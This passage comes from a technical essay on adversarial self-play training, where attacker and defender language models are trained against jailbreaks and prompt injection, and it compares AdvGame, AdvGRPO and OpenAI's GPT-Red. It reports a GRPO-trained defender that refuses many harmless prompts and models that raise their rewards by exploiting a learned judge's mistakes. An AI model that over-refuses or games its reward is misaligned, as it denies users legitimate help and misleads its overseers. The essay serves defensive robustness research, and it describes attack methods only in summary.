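They therefore give the attacker a goal of its own. When the original request is harmful, the attacker wins if the defender complies. When it is harmless, the attacker wins if the defender deflects by steering the conversation to safe related information. The defender's goals are the reverse, but neither side now earns anything for gibberish. Another check rejects attacks that change the meaning of the original request.

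The judge compares two outputs and picks the better one. Both models learn from these choices by direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the defender minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad g(y)=\log\pi(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x),$$

where π is the defender, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the defender makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than the original model did. This corresponds to maximising the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, with strength β. Like the penalty on large weights in the linear game, it leaves only one best response to each prompt.

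Paulus and colleagues conclude that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. The defender's best response to a prompt does not depend on the attacker, so they work it out first and then find the attacker's best response to it. But they acknowledge that the responses they derive depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, which the defender has to guess. The argument therefore leaves out ambiguous prompts, where the two sides could start to cycle.

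If the game is not zero-sum, Robinson's theorem and the regret bound no longer apply, so even the average strategies could keep cycling, as they do in Shapley's game.

### What the moving average does

In AdvGame, the current models do not write the training data. Copies of them do, whose weights are exponential moving averages (EMAs) of the models' past weights. After each step, an average m moves a fraction a of the way towards the current weights θ:

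$$m_{t+1}=(1-a)\,m_t+a\,\theta_{t+1}.$$

The weights from k steps ago therefore have a share of $a(1-a)^k$ in the average. Paulus and colleagues set their parameter to 0.95 and call it a decay rate, which would normally mean a = 0.05. Their printed formula instead gives the newest weights a share of 0.95, so the average would hardly differ from the current model. Removing the averages had a large effect, which fits a = 0.05 better.

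Fictitious play weights all past opponents equally, so after 1,000 rounds the latest 100 have a total weight of 10%. A moving average with a = 0.05 gives the latest 100 steps more than 99% of the weight, leaving almost none for older steps. A player in fictitious play also faces an opponent drawn at random from complete past strategies, while the moving average blends the parameters of past networks into one network, which need not behave like any of them. Finally, a player in fictitious play switches to a full best response each round, while AdvGame takes one gradient step at a time.

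This last difference matters in the game xy. Gradient steps already add up the influence of all past opponents, so averaging the opponent first mainly adds a delay. If both players respond to each other's moving average with a = 0.05 and a step size of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows about 20-fold in 100 steps, compared with 1.64-fold under ordinary simultaneous updates. Optimistic updates stabilize the game because they estimate the opponent's next strategy instead of averaging its past ones.

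The averages still helped a great deal in practice. Paulus and colleagues changed one part of AdvGame at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the defender. The table shows attack success rates on three fixed collections of jailbreaks. GRPO is another reinforcement learning method.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
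| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker not trained to break the defender | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each output separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No moving averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with GRPO and moving averages | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% |

Removing the averages did more harm than leaving the attacker untrained. Paulus and colleagues suspect that a model learning from its own latest outputs overfits to recent changes. If so, the averages may have little to do with the game between the two models. The averaged models also generated the defender's own practice responses, and the ablation did not separate this from their effect on the opponent. Removing the averages while keeping the attacker frozen would be a useful test. If training still got worse, cycling between the two models could not be the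 cause.

The table also shows that on HarmBench, a defender trained against a fixed attacker did nearly as well as one trained against an attacker that was also being trained. Training the attacker helped more on the other two collections, and it halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak.

In a game with a learned judge, rising rewards can be as uninformative about the defender's strength as falling error on FGSM images. Scoring outputs separately gave both models higher rewards during validation but produced a much weaker defender. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which Paulus and colleagues took as a warning that the models were exploiting its mistakes.

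### Is GRPO unstable?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same task and rewards each one according to how it compares with the rest of its group. If an output has reward r and the group has mean μ and standard deviation s, its advantage is

$$\hat A=\frac{r-\mu}{s}.$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

When Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen with GRPO in AdvGame, the rewards fluctuated strongly and the defender's validation reward declined. Adding moving averages made the results worse, as the table shows. DPO can learn from pairs of outputs that another model wrote, but GRPO seems to need outputs from the current model.

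With Llama 3.1 as the defender, GRPO failed in a different way. The defender seems to have settled on refusing too much, complying with only 45.6% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 98.8% before training. Attack success fell to 1.7% on HarmBench and 0.3% on DAN, below the 7.4% and 42.0% that AdvGame reached with DPO.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone, then alternates between the two models in turns of ten steps each. Half of the defender's tasks are attacks and half are harmless requests. The attacker earns one reward for succeeding and another for writing a faithful, coherent prompt. AdvGRPO normalises these rewards separately before combining them so that neither dominates.

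The pretrained attacker won often at first. The defender then improved, and the rewards fluctuated until they levelled off after around 500 steps. Training was planned to end at that point, and the schedule lowers the learning rate towards the end. The rewards may therefore have levelled off because the models had reached a stable point or because their updates had become small.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed parts of the method and trained each version for 300 steps with three random seeds. The table shows mean attack success rates and standard deviations.

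| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Turns of one step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| Rewards combined before normalisation | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |
| Attacker not pretrained | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |

They call all the runs stable because the defender remained helpful on harmless prompts throughout. That rules out a collapse into constant refusal, but it doesn't show whether the two models kept cycling. The results of the last two versions on WildJailbreak also varied more widely between seeds, a sign that these runs were less dependable. With three seeds and standard deviations of 15 points or more, an increase of about 10 points in the mean is weak evidence that a component lowers attack success.

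Pretraining the attacker addresses a problem Wang and Yu had encountered with image classifiers, where the defender overpowered the attacker. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones, so an untrained attacker soon loses almost every time. GRPO then gives the attacker little training signal, because the attacks in a group all get the same reward when they all fail.

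GRPO's formula could also make a game unstable because it gives two outputs with rewards of 0.50 and 0.52 advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two outputs with rewards of 0 and 1. Updates therefore do not automatically become smaller as the differences between strategies shrink near an equilibrium. Neither paper tests whether this caused the fluctuations.

Their scores don't show which method is better. Bullwinkel and colleagues list AdvGame's published results beside their own, and AdvGame has the lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak and DAN. But the untrained Qwen defender scores 18.8% on HarmBench in their table and 31.6% in Paulus and colleagues' table. The two groups used different judges, so a difference between the trained models may partly come from the grading.

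The papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Paulus and colleagues write that better settings or rewards might improve their GRPO results, and Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the rewards, the starting attacker and the length of the turns, among other things. AdvGRPO shows that GRPO can train both sides without an obvious breakdown, but it does not identify which change made this possible.

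### Why the attacks become narrow

An attacker can succeed very often with only a few kinds of attack. Suppose it chooses between two kinds that succeed at rates $s_1$ and $s_2$, and picks the first with probability p. A simple form of reinforcement learning changes the odds at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=s_1-s_2.$$

Against a frozen defender, each kind of attack keeps the same success rate, so even a slight advantage for one kind leads the attacker to abandon the other, although both work. If the defender learns, the attacker's preferred attack becomes less successful and the attacker switches to another. This brings back neglected attacks, but it can also produce the cycling seen with multiplicative weights, in which the attacker uses many strategies over time but only a few at any moment.

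Liu and colleagues observed the narrowing when they trained only the attacker. They gave the attacker 1,000 different requests and mapped its attacks by meaning. The attacks were scattered at first but gathered into a few clusters as training went on. Attacks from self-play stayed 17.8% more varied, as measured by similarity in meaning. This supports training the defender too, though attacks can be more diverse on average and still cycle.

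Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that GRPO reduced the attacker's diversity, and they tried two remedies. One adds a reward for randomness in the choice of words. The other, called OPEFO, rescales the updates so that randomness neither rises nor falls overall. They trained three attackers for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1 and sampled eight attacks for each test request:

| Measure | No remedy | Reward for randomness | OPEFO |
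|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO changed little. The reward for randomness made the wording more varied but lowered the attacks' success rate by about ten points, and a slightly larger reward made the text incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that even the more varied ones mostly relied on the same basic approach. Both remedies act on individual words, and an attacker can change its words without changing its strategy. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly, or training against a varied group of defenders.

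This experiment used a frozen defender, so it does not show how diverse the attacks stayed during co-training. Liu and colleagues had also seen attacks narrow against a frozen defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their co-trained defender remained weak on DAN because the attacks were narrow. They stop training the defender once the attacker's reward levels off, because further training might overfit it to those few attacks.

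### The dips in GPT-Red's training

OpenAI's GPT-Red is an attacker that can test a draft attack on the defender, read the response and revise the attack before submitting it. In its main setting, it may change one piece of outside material that the defender reads, such as a search result. An automatic check gives invalid attacks a reward of zero. The attacker earns a reward when its attack succeeds, and the defender earns one when it resists the attack and completes its original task.

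Wallace and colleagues studied the dynamics in smaller, controlled runs before the full one. The attacker tried to make a small GPT-5-series model break its developer's instructions, and both models learned at the same time. The attack success rate against a given defender dipped repeatedly during training. They attribute each dip to the defender learning to resist one strategy, after which the attacker moved on to another.

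Such dips would also appear if the attacker were cycling through the same strategies. For example, one attacker might use strategies A, B, A and B, while another uses A, B, C and D. If each defender learns to resist the current strategy, but the first defender forgets the previous one each time, the attacker's success rate will rise and fall in the same way in both training logs.

Wallace and colleagues got more informative results by testing saved attackers against earlier and later defenders. Against all of these defenders, attackers improved nearly monotonically over training. In the two-feature game, by contrast, a new attacker beats only every other defender, and the next attacker beats the rest. The attacker in Wallace and colleagues' run therefore does not seem to have returned to its old strategies. They also report that more complex kinds of attack appeared only later in training.

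This is weaker evidence about the defender. GPT-Red's attackers can query the defender before committing to an attack, so a skilled one may learn many strategies and use whichever works. It could then do better against every defender even if the defenders repeatedly became vulnerable to old attacks again. Replaying stored early attacks against the later defenders would test whether this happens.

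In a separate measurement, the defender's robustness on held-out tests rose roughly steadily during self-play, which suggests that it was not losing much. Robustness also rose faster and ended higher than in runs with frozen attackers, whether or not those attackers could test their drafts on the defender. This agrees with AdvGame, where training the attacker also lowered attack success, though only slightly on HarmBench.

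Attackers trained against a frozen defender worked well mainly against that defender and did worse against others. They were also more likely to suffer mode collapse, though self-play did not always prevent it. In preliminary runs with a single defender that also learned, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This qualifies Liu and colleagues' finding that self-play produces more varied attacks than attacker-only training, since those attacks may still not be varied enough.

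Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. If no single attack works on all of them, the attacker gains by probing each defender and choosing its attack accordingly. After an early training run against nine frozen defenders, they tried the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. Many did not transfer well, so the attacker had evidently learned to adapt to its opponent.

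That comparison does not measure the benefit of adding defenders, because it includes no matching attacker trained against a single defender. The claim that more defenders prevent mode collapse is based on the preliminary runs, for which Wallace and colleagues give no figures. The nine defenders were also frozen, so the experiment does not show how a whole group would evolve together. Liu and colleagues mention another 2025 project, by Wang and colleagues, that uses a population in adversarial reinforcement learning against prompt injection.

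All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, mostly as charts, and outsiders cannot retrain the models. The dips and the cross-round results come from runs with a smaller defender than the full GPT-Red run used, and the full run may have behaved differently.

### Testing the finished defenders

Besides using fixed collections of jailbreaks, Paulus and colleagues ran new attacks against each finished defender. PAIR and TAP search for readable prompts by querying the defender, while GCG uses its gradients to find strings that may be unreadable. These are the success rates on HarmBench requests:

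| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama, before training | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

AdvGame's advantage is largest against readable attacks, the kind it trained on. Against GCG, it does about as well as Self-RedTeam, and roughly a quarter of the attacks succeed. The attack methods ran with their default settings, a milder test than the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Paulus and colleagues also tried their own trained attacker, which succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the untrained Qwen model and 11.3% against AdvGame's defender. The 11.3% figure is less reassuring than the first table entries because the defender had trained against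 this same attacker.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their attackers against models the attackers had not faced in training, but tested their defenders only on standard benchmarks. If an attacker transfers well, it has learned general strategies, but its transfer does not measure how long a new attacker would need to break the defender trained alongside it.

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for training its production model, GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of these attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also let GPT-Red write new attacks against the finished model and revise its attempts. Fewer than 4% of its attempts at prompt injection through outside material succeeded.

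This is a stronger test than replaying old attacks, since GPT-Red could respond to the new defender. But GPT-Red had trained against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had then learned from its attacks. The image classifiers that resisted familiar attacks often failed against a newly trained attack network. A comparable test would continue GPT-Red's training against a frozen GPT-5.6, or train another attacker from a different starting point, and record how much computing power the attacker needs before its success rate rises.
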